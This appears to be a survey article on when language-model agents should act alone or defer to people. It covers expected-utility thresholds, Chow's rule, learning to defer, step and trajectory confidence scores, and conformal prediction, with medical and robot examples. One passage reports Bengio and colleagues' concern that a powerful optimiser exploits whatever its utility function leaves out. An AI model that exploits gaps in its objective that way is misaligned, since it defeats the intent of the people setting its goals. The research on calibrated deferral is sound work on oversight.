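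Forecasting the result of a test may be the hardest part. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares two predictions a controller might make before a language model uses a tool: whether the model needs help, and how much the tool would improve its answer. Value of information is a prediction of the second kind. Need depends on the model and the task, and the researchers could estimate it from the model's internal activations. Usefulness is harder to predict, because a tool may return poor results and the model may make poor use of good ones. Controllers that predicted usefulness did only slightly better than letting the model decide.

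### Someone must choose the utilities

All the conclusions in the worked example depend on the assigned losses of 20, 2 and 0.3. If the loss from untreated disease were 40, the treatment threshold would fall from 10% to 5%. If the loss from treatment were 4, perhaps because someone counted antibiotic resistance among its harms, the threshold would rise to 20%. The patient, the hospital and the insurer may all prefer different numbers, and Bayes' rule provides no way to choose between them.

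Supporters answer that an agent without stated utilities still makes trade-offs implicitly. If it treats patients at a stated risk of 15% but not at 8%, it acts as if a missed case were between 6 and 12 times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) develops a method for inferring such trade-offs from a model's choices. The method also needs the model's probabilities, because a cautious choice may reflect either a high estimate of the risk or a heavy weight on missed cases. Where probabilities and utilities are explicit, a hospital can inspect the utilities and change them without retraining the model. In the software example of Vatsa and Eiers, a missed fault counts as two hours of a developer's time, an unnecessary reversal as one hour and a question to a colleague as fifteen minutes, and anyone who disagrees can substitute other figures.

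Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues would treat the losses as uncertain and learn them from feedback. For a single choice, the agent can simply use the average, which is 20 if the loss from untreated disease is equally likely to be 10 or 30. Averaging handles one person's uncertainty, but it gives no reason why a patient who puts the loss at 30 should accept a threshold set partly by someone who puts it at 10.

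Bengio and colleagues are more sceptical of stated utilities. They argue that nobody can write down everything people care about, and that a powerful optimiser will exploit whatever the utility function leaves out. Their guardrail needs only a definition of harm and a limit on its probability. People still have to choose both, but the system doesn't search for the action that scores highest.

Very large losses are a problem for either design because the larger the possible loss, the more the decision depends on small probabilities, which are the hardest to check. If a single untreated case carried a loss of 10,000 and treatment still carried a loss of 2, the threshold would be 0.0002. Rates of 1 in 10,000 and 4 in 10,000 fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and a hospital would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to tell them apart.

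## The view that a calibrated confidence score should decide when an agent acts alone

Before an agent can choose by expected utility, a designer has to list the possible states, estimate how often each source of evidence errs, and assign a utility to every combination of action and outcome. Supporters of a simpler view want to compare one number, the agent's confidence that it is right, with a threshold. The agent acts alone if its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise thinks again, gathers more evidence or hands the case to a person.

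The case for this view is mostly practical. A hospital can add stated confidence to a system it didn't build, and anyone who records the outcomes can check the confidence against them. A threshold is also a single setting that a safety committee can understand, and raise after an incident. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* and describe a shift in research from scoring finished outputs to using scores to steer a model while it works. Some of these methods also reduce computation. One cut it by more than half, and improved accuracy, by reserving extra reasoning for the uncertain parts of a problem.

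### Chow's rejection rule

For a single decision with fixed costs, a threshold on a calibrated score gives the same choices as a full expected-utility calculation. This is Chow's result. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and declining to answer costs $\lambda$. If the most probable diagnosis has probability $p$, giving it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Any other diagnosis is more likely to be wrong, so the only real alternative is to decline. Declining is cheaper when $1-p > \lambda$, so the agent should decline if

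$$\max_y P(y \mid x) < 1-\lambda$$

where $x$ is the case and $y$ runs over the possible diagnoses. If a referral costs a tenth as much as a misdiagnosis, the agent should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The threshold depends on the costs and not on the model, so the hospital can switch to a new model without changing it, provided that the new model's scores are also calibrated.

The ten patients from the first section, seven of whom the agent diagnosed correctly, illustrate what happens with other scores. The table gives the total penalty from following Chow's rule with each of the three sets of scores, for three different referral penalties.

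| Confidence assigned | Referral costs 0.1 | Referral costs 0.2 | Referral costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for five, 40% for five | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% for five, 85% for five | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 70% for all ten | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The overconfident scores in the second row do well at the first price only because the 90% threshold happens to fall between 85% and 95%. At the second price the threshold is 80%, so the agent answers every case and makes all three errors. The constant score is calibrated, but an agent using it can only refer every case or none.

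A hospital with enough past cases can avoid the problem in the second row by choosing the threshold based on how those cases turned out. Any threshold between 85% and 95% would separate the two groups at every price. Scores that rank cases well are therefore enough if someone tunes the threshold on similar cases. Calibrated scores let the hospital set the threshold from the costs alone. Developers can also rescale the scores or train the model to be better calibrated.

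### Deferring to an expert

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral. In practice a referred case goes to someone who may also get it wrong, and who may be much better at some cases than at others. A method from 2018 called learning to defer includes the expert's errors in the calculation. Lin and colleagues give its objective as

$$\min_{f,r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,\big(\ell(m(x),y)+c_{\text{ask}}\big)\big]$$

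Here $f(x)$ is the agent's answer, $m(x)$ is the expert's, $\ell$ is the loss from an answer when the truth is $y$, and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it doesn't. Each case therefore incurs one of two losses, and the total is lowest when the agent picks the smaller one every time. It should defer only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(m(x),y)\mid x] + c_{\text{ask}}$$

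Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and asking a specialist as a loss of 0.05. For a patient with an obscure illness, the agent has a 30% chance of error and the specialist has a 28% chance. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.33 (0.28 + 0.05), against 0.30 for acting alone, so the agent should keep the case. For a second patient, the agent has a 15% chance of error, but the specialist recognises the condition on sight and has only a 2% chance. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.07, so the agent should hand this case over. A rule that lets the agent act alone when its confidence is at least 80% would make the wrong choice in both cases.

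The agent's own confidence is therefore not enough to decide when an expert should take over. Someone also has to estimate how often the expert errs on similar cases, which is hard if doctors rarely learn the true diagnosis. To train the agent, programmers usually replace an objective like this with a smoother one that a computer can minimise. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that common replacements based on confidence can miss the best rule even with unlimited data. Their solution treats "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses.

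An agent faces this choice at every step. In the direct extension of Chow's rule, it estimates from the history so far the probability that the whole task will succeed, and continues while that estimate is at least $1-\lambda$. But the value of help changes as the agent works. A specialist who sees the patient with the fever before the first dose of antibiotics can still order useful blood cultures, but one who arrives a day later may be too late. Waiting gives the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible step in the meantime. Lin and colleagues conclude that the score has to fall early enough for someone to act on it, which calibration and AUROC don't measure when they are computed at the end of a run.

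### Reflecting when confidence drops

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built a system called AUQ that applies a threshold at every step. The agent writes a proposed action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation of its doubts. AUQ logs the confidence and explanation next to the action, so the model can still read its original doubts at later steps.

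If the confidence reaches the threshold, the agent carries out the action. If it doesn't, AUQ sets the proposal aside and prompts the model to address the doubts it has just written down. The model then makes $N$ new proposals in parallel, three in the experiments, each with its own confidence $c_k$. AUQ gives each distinct action $a$ the score

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\,\mathbb{1}[a_k = a]$$

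where the last factor is 1 if proposal $k$ is equivalent to $a$ and 0 otherwise. An action thus needs both high confidence and agreement.

Suppose the agent first proposes antibiotics with confidence 0.6 and notes that it has seen no culture results. Two of the three new proposals are to draw blood for culture, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is again antibiotics, with 0.95. Drawing cultures scores 0.57 and antibiotics 0.32, so drawing cultures becomes the preferred action. The agent normally works from only the last few steps of its log to save computation, but if the highest score is still below the threshold, AUQ loads the full log and repeats the reflection. If one of the three proposals differs from the other two, the highest possible score is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.9 any disagreement triggers another reflection with the full log.

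Zhang, Choubey and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Success rose from 63.6% to 74.3% on the household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% in the shop. Most of the improvement came from reflection, which on its own reached 72.9% and 38.6%. Keeping the doubts in memory without reflecting added only about two points in each case. Sampling several actions and taking a vote, which requires no threshold, achieved a good part of the gain, reaching 69.5% and 37.1%. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance of success and computation. At 0.95 the agent began checking trivial steps, and computation rose steeply for little benefit.

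Reflection also changed the confidence score that triggers it. Confidence generally rose after reflection, but often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs had usually started with high confidence, which left less room for an increase. But in the hardest cases, reflection sometimes made the model more confident in a mistaken plan. AUQ then records the higher score in the log, where later steps use it as a sign that the plan is sound. AUQ also has no option to abstain or call a person, so it always acts after reflecting. In a hospital, a doctor most needs to see the cases in which reflection fails, and a rule based on confidence after reflection may miss them.

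The agents' confidence at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones well, with an AUROC of 0.913 on the household tasks even without AUQ, but by then the task is over. The lowest confidence at any point in a run is closer to what a monitor would watch, and it had an AUROC of 0.667 without AUQ and 0.791 with it.

### Restarting after a low-confidence finish

A simpler design uses the score only once, after the agent has finished. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agent gives its answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it starts a new attempt, up to a limit of ten. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the answer with the highest confidence. The instructions forbid the agent from replying that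 it couldn't find an answer, so it can express doubt mainly through its confidence score.

The confidence scores were badly calibrated but still useful for ranking. The most accurate model in the 90% to 94% confidence band, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70% and more than double the overall average when confidence was above 95%.

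BrowseConf therefore never reads the number as a probability. Ou, Li and colleagues ran the agent once on a separate set of questions and chose the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{\text{Acc}(C \ge \tau) - \text{Acc}}{\text{Acc}} \ge \frac{k}{100}$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy on all the questions and $\text{Acc}(C \ge \tau)$ is the accuracy on those with confidence of at least $\tau$. If the agent is right 40% of the time overall and $k$ is 20, the answers above the threshold must be right at least 48% of the time. Raising $k$ from 5 to 10 helped much more than raising it from 10 to 20.

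The next table gives the results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Each entry is the percentage of correct answers, followed by the average number of attempts per question.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 (1) | 29.5 (1) |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5 (10) | 36.7 (10) |
| Vote of ten weighted by confidence | 52.2 (10) | 38.7 (10) |
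| Restart from scratch | 52.1 (3.8) | 41.3 (5.7) |
| Restart, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5 (3.9) | 41.8 (5.7) |
| At least one of ten attempts correct | 70.3 (10) | 68.6 (10) |

Restarting matched or beat the votes with roughly half the attempts or fewer. The advantage was less consistent on a Chinese version of the benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59.2% when restarting from scratch, slightly below the votes, and 54.3% when told to avoid its earlier answers. That instruction rules out the right answer whenever the agent has already found it but reported low confidence.

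The last row shows how much a better confidence score could improve results. In about 70% of cases, at least one of ten attempts was right, but the confidence scores often failed to identify it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues explain that choosing between attempts requires a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Methods that are well calibrated across many questions are often weak at this.

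Restarting also requires that a failed attempt do no harm. An agent can repeat a web search ten times because searching doesn't change the web. A diagnostic agent can also reread a patient's records, but it can't undo a dose of medication once the patient has received it.

### Why calibrated steps need not give a calibrated whole

Suppose a hospital lets an agent work alone only if it has at least a 90% chance of completing the whole work-up correctly. The agent gives a confidence score for each step, and the obvious way to estimate the overall chance is to multiply the scores. The main formal objection to letting calibrated confidence decide when an agent acts alone is that this product can be badly wrong even if every step's score is perfectly calibrated.

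Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that must succeed at two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 1/2 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the scores gives 1/4. But if one toss of a fair coin decides both steps, and both succeed on heads, the true chance of success is 1/2. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the chance is 0. No score computed from each step separately can distinguish these agents.

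For any two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$, this is $1/4 + \rho/4$, which covers both coins. Positive correlation is more natural for agents because steps often share a cause of failure. If the patient's record is incomplete, the agent is more likely to get both the diagnosis and the dose wrong.

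The objection depends partly on what counts as success at a step. In the second coin example, one could argue that the first step fails whenever it makes the second one impossible. Multiplication works under that definition, provided each step's probability takes the earlier successes into account. But labeling a step this way requires knowing whether a successful continuation still exists, which is what the agent was trying to find out. The argument also assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step, but agents that retry can succeed despite an early failure.

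For longer tasks, let $R$ be the probability that all $T$ steps succeed. A correct product does exist:

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The usual mistake is to replace $q_t$ with $p_t$, the step's overall success rate. Lin and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the sum of the gaps between $q_t$ and $p_t$, and that each gap is

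$$q_t - p_t = \rho_t\,\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the probability of no failure before step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between success at step $t$ and a clean record before it. The last factor grows as clean records become rarer. With a success rate of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.1, the gap is 0.01 if 90% of runs are still clean and 0.06 if only 20% are. A weak dependence that is harmless in a short task can therefore matter in a long one. The bound also becomes useless in long tasks. With 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time after a clean start, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push it above 1.

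### Two errors that can oppose each other

This result concerns the true success rates of the steps, whereas an agent multiplies its stated confidences, which may be wrong as well. The difference between the product of the confidences $c_t$ and the actual reliability has two parts:

$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Big(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Big) - \Big(R - \prod_t p_t\Big)$$

When an agent estimates a task's reliability by multiplying its confidence in each step, error can come from misjudging the steps and from dependence between them. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time but the agent states 95%. The stated confidences multiply to 0.60 and the true rates to 0.35, so an error of 5 points at each step becomes one of 25 points for the task. If failures also tend to occur together, the actual reliability might be 0.45. The product of the true rates would then be 10 points too low, but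 the agent's estimate would still be 15 points too high because of its overconfidence.

The direction of the error matters for safety. A confidence score that is too high lets the agent act alone when it shouldn't, while one that is too low makes it hand over cases it could have managed.

Lin and colleagues measured the two parts in an experiment with chains of four unrelated questions from school mathematics and trivia. The agent answered the questions either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition. Expected calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains when the four confidences were multiplied. Errors were correlated only for mathematics questions in a shared conversation, and that correlation was small (0.089) and barely distinguishable from zero. In that condition, overconfidence raised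 the estimate by 0.468, and dependence offset only 0.048 of that. A small model that learned to combine the same four confidences removed most of the error without accounting for dependence.

In that experiment the main problem was therefore bad scores for the steps, and the coin example mattered little. But the questions were unrelated, so an error in one could affect the others in few ways. In a household task, however, an agent that puts a cup in the wrong cupboard has to deal with the consequences.

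Lin and colleagues therefore ran the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B through 512 attempts at ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal, which a planner built into the simulator can compute from any position. At step 20, the product of the measured success rates was 0.490, while the actual probability of having made no wrong step was 0.622. At step 50, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The actual probability was higher both times, as expected under positive dependence. The bound on the gap was 0.233 at step 20, compared with an actual gap of 0.132, but by step 50 it had grown to 0.757 and gave little information.

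Some of that dependence probably comes from differences in task difficulty rather than from errors spreading, since a run with one mistake is more likely to be on a hard task and so to contain a second. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task removes this effect, and it reduced the measured correlation from 0.079 to 0.035, only just distinguishable from zero. The correlation within tasks was higher under two stricter definitions of a correct step, at 0.178 and 0.395. The smaller model Llama-3.1-8B also had clear correlations under the stricter definitions but not under the lenient one.

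The agents' stated confidence for single steps in these tasks was too low at all 50 positions, unlike in the question chains, where it was too high. Both errors would then lower the product, and an agent using it would ask for help too often. Multiplied confidences may therefore err on the safe side or the dangerous side, and finding out which requires testing the particular agent on its own kind of task.

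### Estimating uncertainty for the whole trajectory

Supporters of a single score can accept all of this and still keep the threshold. They need a score for the trajectory that doesn't treat the steps as separate. Oh and colleagues provide a general formula, using the notation of the agent loop from the first section:

$$U(\mathcal{F}_{\le T}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[U(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i,E_i)\Big]$$

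Here $\mathcal{F}_{\le T}$ is the trajectory up to turn $T$, and $U$ is a measure of uncertainty such as entropy. The first term covers the task and the user's request. For each turn, the formula adds the uncertainty of the agent's action and of what comes back from the patient or the laboratory. Each term is conditioned on the history so far, so the sum accounts for dependence between terms. Many older methods use only part of this sum. Scores for a single answer keep one action term, while methods for multi-step reasoning keep the action terms but leave out the observations. Some multi-step methods use only the most uncertain step or a weighted average.

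But total uncertainty isn't the same as the chance of failure. In both coin examples the total is one bit, because the first outcome carries one bit of entropy and the second adds none once the first is known. Yet one agent succeeds half the time and the other never does. Entropy can also be high because several actions would work equally well. Oh and colleagues require a good measure to be lower, on average, for successful runs than for failed ones, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

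They also tried existing scores on customer-service tasks, averaging token-based uncertainty or stated confidence over the agent's own turns. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 were each tested on support for a retailer and for a telecom company. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, with several results close to chance. The existing scores left out the observation terms, so the experiment shows the weakness of current practice but doesn't test the full formula.

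Other researchers have tried to give more weight to the steps that matter most. SAUP (situation awareness uncertainty propagation) multiplies each step's uncertainty by a learned weight for how critical the situation is, then adds the results. Suppose a work-up has three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. Their plain average is 0.27. If the middle step is the decision to give an antibiotic and has a weight of 0.8, while the other two each have a weight of 0.1, the weighted total is 0.50.

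UProp splits the uncertainty at each step into a part that arises there and a part inherited from earlier decisions. It samples alternative paths and compares the actions the agent would take on each. If a different reading of the heart murmur at turn two would change the scan ordered at turn nine, some of the uncertainty at turn nine comes from turn two. The method is designed to measure only epistemic uncertainty, and its extra sampling requires more computation than asking the agent for a confidence score.

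Holistic Trajectory Calibration estimates the probability of success directly from the record of a run. It extracts features of the whole process, from broad trends to the stability of individual steps, and fits a simple model that converts them into a calibrated confidence. Lin and colleagues report that its developers found good calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks, including on kinds of task that the model had not been fitted to. This is consistent with the result for question chains, where learning to combine the scores worked far better than multiplying them. The method requires completed runs with known outcomes, similar to those the agent will face.

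The most recent of these methods drops the idea that a trajectory is a sequence. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, treat it as a graph in which each event is a point and links connect events that bear on one another. Their method, RUPA, recognises seven kinds of link, including a repeated action, a reply that signals an error, and a step that builds on an earlier one. Uncertainty flows along the links to the current step. The weight of a link from event $i$ to step $t$ is

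$$w_{it} = \rho_{\tau_{it}}\;\tilde r_{it}\;\delta^{\,\text{age}(i,t)-1}$$

where $\rho_{\tau_{it}}$ is a learned factor for that kind of link, $\tilde r_{it}$ is the strength of the link, and $\delta$, set at 0.8, makes older events count for less. The default strength is 0.95 for a repetition and 0.35 for a step that merely came just before. Leaving the learned factor aside, a repeated action from three steps back has a weight of 0.61, which is more than the 0.35 of the immediately preceding step. This suits an agent that keeps ordering the same uninformative scan with other actions in between.

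Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with SAUP, UProp and simpler scores on customer-service, programming and general research tasks. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model running the agent | Token entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
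| Gemma4-26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

All three trajectory methods beat token entropy on every model. RUPA had the best average each time, but it didn't score highest on every benchmark. On customer service with GPT-oss-120B, it scored 0.577 and UProp scored 0.716. The links seem to matter, since replacing them with random ones lowered RUPA's average on MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681. The score also helped the agent based on Qwen3.5-27B choose actions during a task. When the agent sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk score, it solved 21.3% of the programming tasks, compared with 10.5% when it picked at random.

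The choice of model made more difference than the choice of method. Plain token entropy on Gemma4-31B did better than RUPA on any of the other five models. Apart from Holistic Trajectory Calibration, these methods mainly rank risk. Chow's rule needs a probability, so a hospital would still have to use its own past cases to convert the ranking into probabilities. SAUP, UProp and RUPA also used token probabilities in this comparison, which rules out many commercial models.

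### Doubt lost between components

Better scores for the trajectory don't help if a component never receives them. Many agents consist of several components, such as one that reads the record, one that chooses a diagnosis and one that orders treatment. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that these components usually pass on a decision without the uncertainty behind it. If the first component puts the probability that the patient has no penicillin allergy at 55%, it fills in a field with "no known allergy", just as it would at 99%. The next component receives a valid entry and may treat it as far more reliable than it is. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering.

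A threshold at a later step can fail even if the score it uses is calibrated for the input it assumes. Suppose the treatment component gives a 97% probability that penicillin is safe, and this is accurate whenever the allergy field is right. If the field has a 55% chance of being right, and the drug is unsafe whenever it is wrong, the overall chance that penicillin is safe is about 53%, but a system with a 90% threshold would still go ahead because it uses the 97% score.

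The obvious remedy is to send a confidence score or a written explanation with each decision. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues found that an uncertainty signal from the earlier component reduced overconfidence in the later one for every model they tested. However, they consider a single number insufficient because it doesn't indicate whether the receiver should repeat a search, ask the user or choose another tool. They propose passing on part of the first model's internal activations, either by adding a few vectors to the next model's input or by copying the first model's internal state directly.

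Their evidence for this stronger proposal is preliminary. They had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer trivia questions several times and labelled it uncertain when its answers differed in meaning. They then tried to predict that label from the answer alone, from a numerical score, from a written account of the doubt, and from the internal activations. The activations gave the best predictions, which shows that they contain information about the model's doubt that the text leaves out. However, the experiment didn't involve an agent completing a long task. The proposal also requires access to the models' internals and components that can read one another's activations. A hospital that combines commercial systems from different companies would have neither and would need to rely on numbers and written explanations.

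## The view that statistical guarantees should come first

A confidence threshold controls errors only if the scores are calibrated or someone has tuned the threshold on similar cases. People who put statistical guarantees first accept that a language model's probabilities may be badly wrong, and rely only on past cases with known answers to keep errors at a chosen rate. A hospital can choose that rate, say one case in ten, before it knows how good the model is. If the model is poor, it lists more possible diagnoses or calls a doctor more often, but the error rate stays where the hospital set it.

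The main method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s. It gives a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. The method guarantees a minimum coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets its threshold on cases that the model didn't see in training. Suppose a hospital has 99 such patients with confirmed diagnoses and accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%. It first runs the model on each patient and computes a score from the probability $\hat p$ that the model gave to the true diagnosis $y_i$:

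$$s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If a patient had endocarditis and the model gave endocarditis a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability.

The hospital then sorts the scores of its $n$ patients and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

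and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. For each new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of 0.15 or more.

| New patient | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 | First two diagnoses |
| Unclear case | 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08 | First four diagnoses |

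The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 past patients and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. If no scores are tied, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Her set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be good. With a worse model, the 90th smallest score might be 0.95. The set would then include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.05, so the clear case would get all four diagnoses and the unclear case all five. Coverage would still be 90%, but sets that include every diagnosis would be little help to a doctor.

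Very low error rates require many confirmed cases. With 99 patients and a target of 1%, the threshold is the largest of their scores. For any lower target, $k$ is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the set must include every diagnosis. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 patients.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the options that meet a conformal threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right action or stops the robot.

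For example, suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means. If people always answer correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the right option is missing from the set of options that pass, so coverage of 85% guarantees the right choice in at least 85% of cases.

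In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. The same model without help was correct 62% of the time. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a limit, needed help in 81% of trials to match it. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot had to ask for help in 86% of cases. As supporters promise, the weaker model needed more help but did not make more errors.

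The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the theory assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, fewer than it planned correctly. The theory also assumes that the people helping the robot never make mistakes. If a robot asks for help in two thirds of cases and people choose wrongly in a tenth of those, up to 7 more tasks in 100 will fail.

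Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model reason about whether an instruction is ambiguous, and finds that KnowNo asks much more often than this method when the instruction is clear. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tuned a small language model to produce smaller prediction sets in a simulated grid world. Before training, every set contained all six actions, so the robot met its 95% target by asking at every step. After ordinary fine-tuning, it asked at 12.7% of steps and completed 41.2% of missions without help. Adding a penalty for sets with more than one action changed these figures to 9.7% and 49.8%. *CommCP* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents by applying conformal prediction to the messages they exchange while exploring a space together.

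### Prediction sets and cautious decisions

A prediction set has no probabilities attached, so an agent can't use it to calculate expected utility. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that sets suit a different kind of decision maker. Calibrated probabilities are the right input for someone who wants the best average result. A risk-averse decision maker may instead want the best result that they can count on with a probability of $1-\alpha$, a quantity that financiers call value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a well-designed prediction set contains everything this person needs, and that the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad:

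$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the prediction set for case $x$, and $u(a,y)$ is the utility of action $a$ if $y$ is the truth.

Suppose that endocarditis is the 0.25 diagnosis in the clear case above and that none of the other three illnesses needs treatment. As in the earlier treatment example, treating has a loss of 2 whatever the patient has, and leaving endocarditis untreated has a loss of 20. Because endocarditis is in the set, the worst possible loss is 2 with treatment and 20 without, so the rule is to treat.

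But if endocarditis is the diagnosis with probability 0.08, it falls outside the set, and the patient goes untreated under the rule. This would be true even if untreated endocarditis carried a loss of 200, in which case the expected loss would be 16 without treatment and 2 with it. A rule based on value at risk limits how often things go badly, but not how badly they go when they do. It can therefore be less cautious than expected utility when a rare outcome is catastrophic.

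Kiyani and colleagues partly address this by designing the sets around the utilities, so that a set can include a diagnosis because missing it would be harmful. In their experiments, including one on medical diagnosis, these sets gave higher utility than earlier conformal methods at the same level of risk. Their theory covers single decisions and would need to be extended for an agent that makes a series of them.

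### The guarantee is an average

Coverage of 90% is an average over patients and doesn't mean that each patient's list has a 90% chance of containing her disease. If 90% of patients have common illnesses that their lists always include, and 10% have rare ones that their lists never include, coverage is still 90%. A hospital can set a separate threshold for each group, but it then needs enough confirmed cases in each, and rare diseases have the fewest.

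The average also includes the cases that the agent hands over, which matters if it acts alone only when the set contains one diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients get a one-diagnosis set, and the only ten sets that omit the correct diagnosis are among those 20. Coverage is still 90%, but half of the agent's unassisted diagnoses are wrong. KnowNo's guarantee has the same limitation because it applies to all tasks together, not specifically to those the robot does without help.

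The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past cases. A different 99 patients would have given a different threshold, and the true coverage of any one threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore collected 400 past scenarios and set a stricter threshold, which gave them a 99% chance of getting one that met the target. Labelling the scenarios took about four hours for tasks with several steps, but confirming 400 difficult diagnoses would take much longer.

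### Dependence between an agent's steps

Each case so far has involved one prediction. An agent makes many predictions, and its actions affect its later inputs, so the steps of a run aren't exchangeable. Lin and colleagues list this lack of exchangeability as the main limitation of coverage as a measure for agents.

Errors can also accumulate across steps, and as with multiplied confidence scores, the total depends on how the steps are related. If the prediction set misses the right action 10% of the time at each of three steps, between 10% and 30% of runs contain at least one miss. Without a model of how the steps depend on each other, the only safe upper limit for $T$ steps is $T$ times the rate for one step, which at a 10% rate reaches 100% after ten steps.

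The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the steps. If the total is 10% over ten steps, each step may miss only 1% of the time. With 99 past cases, the threshold at each step would be the largest score, so a single odd case could fill every set with unlikely actions.

KnowNo avoids this by treating each whole run as one case. For every past run, Ren and colleagues take the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step and subtract it from one. A run with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 for the correct actions scores 0.6. They use these worst-step scores to set a threshold, which they apply at every step of a new run. If a run's worst step passes the threshold, all its other steps do too, so the error rate covers the whole run, however its steps depend on one another.

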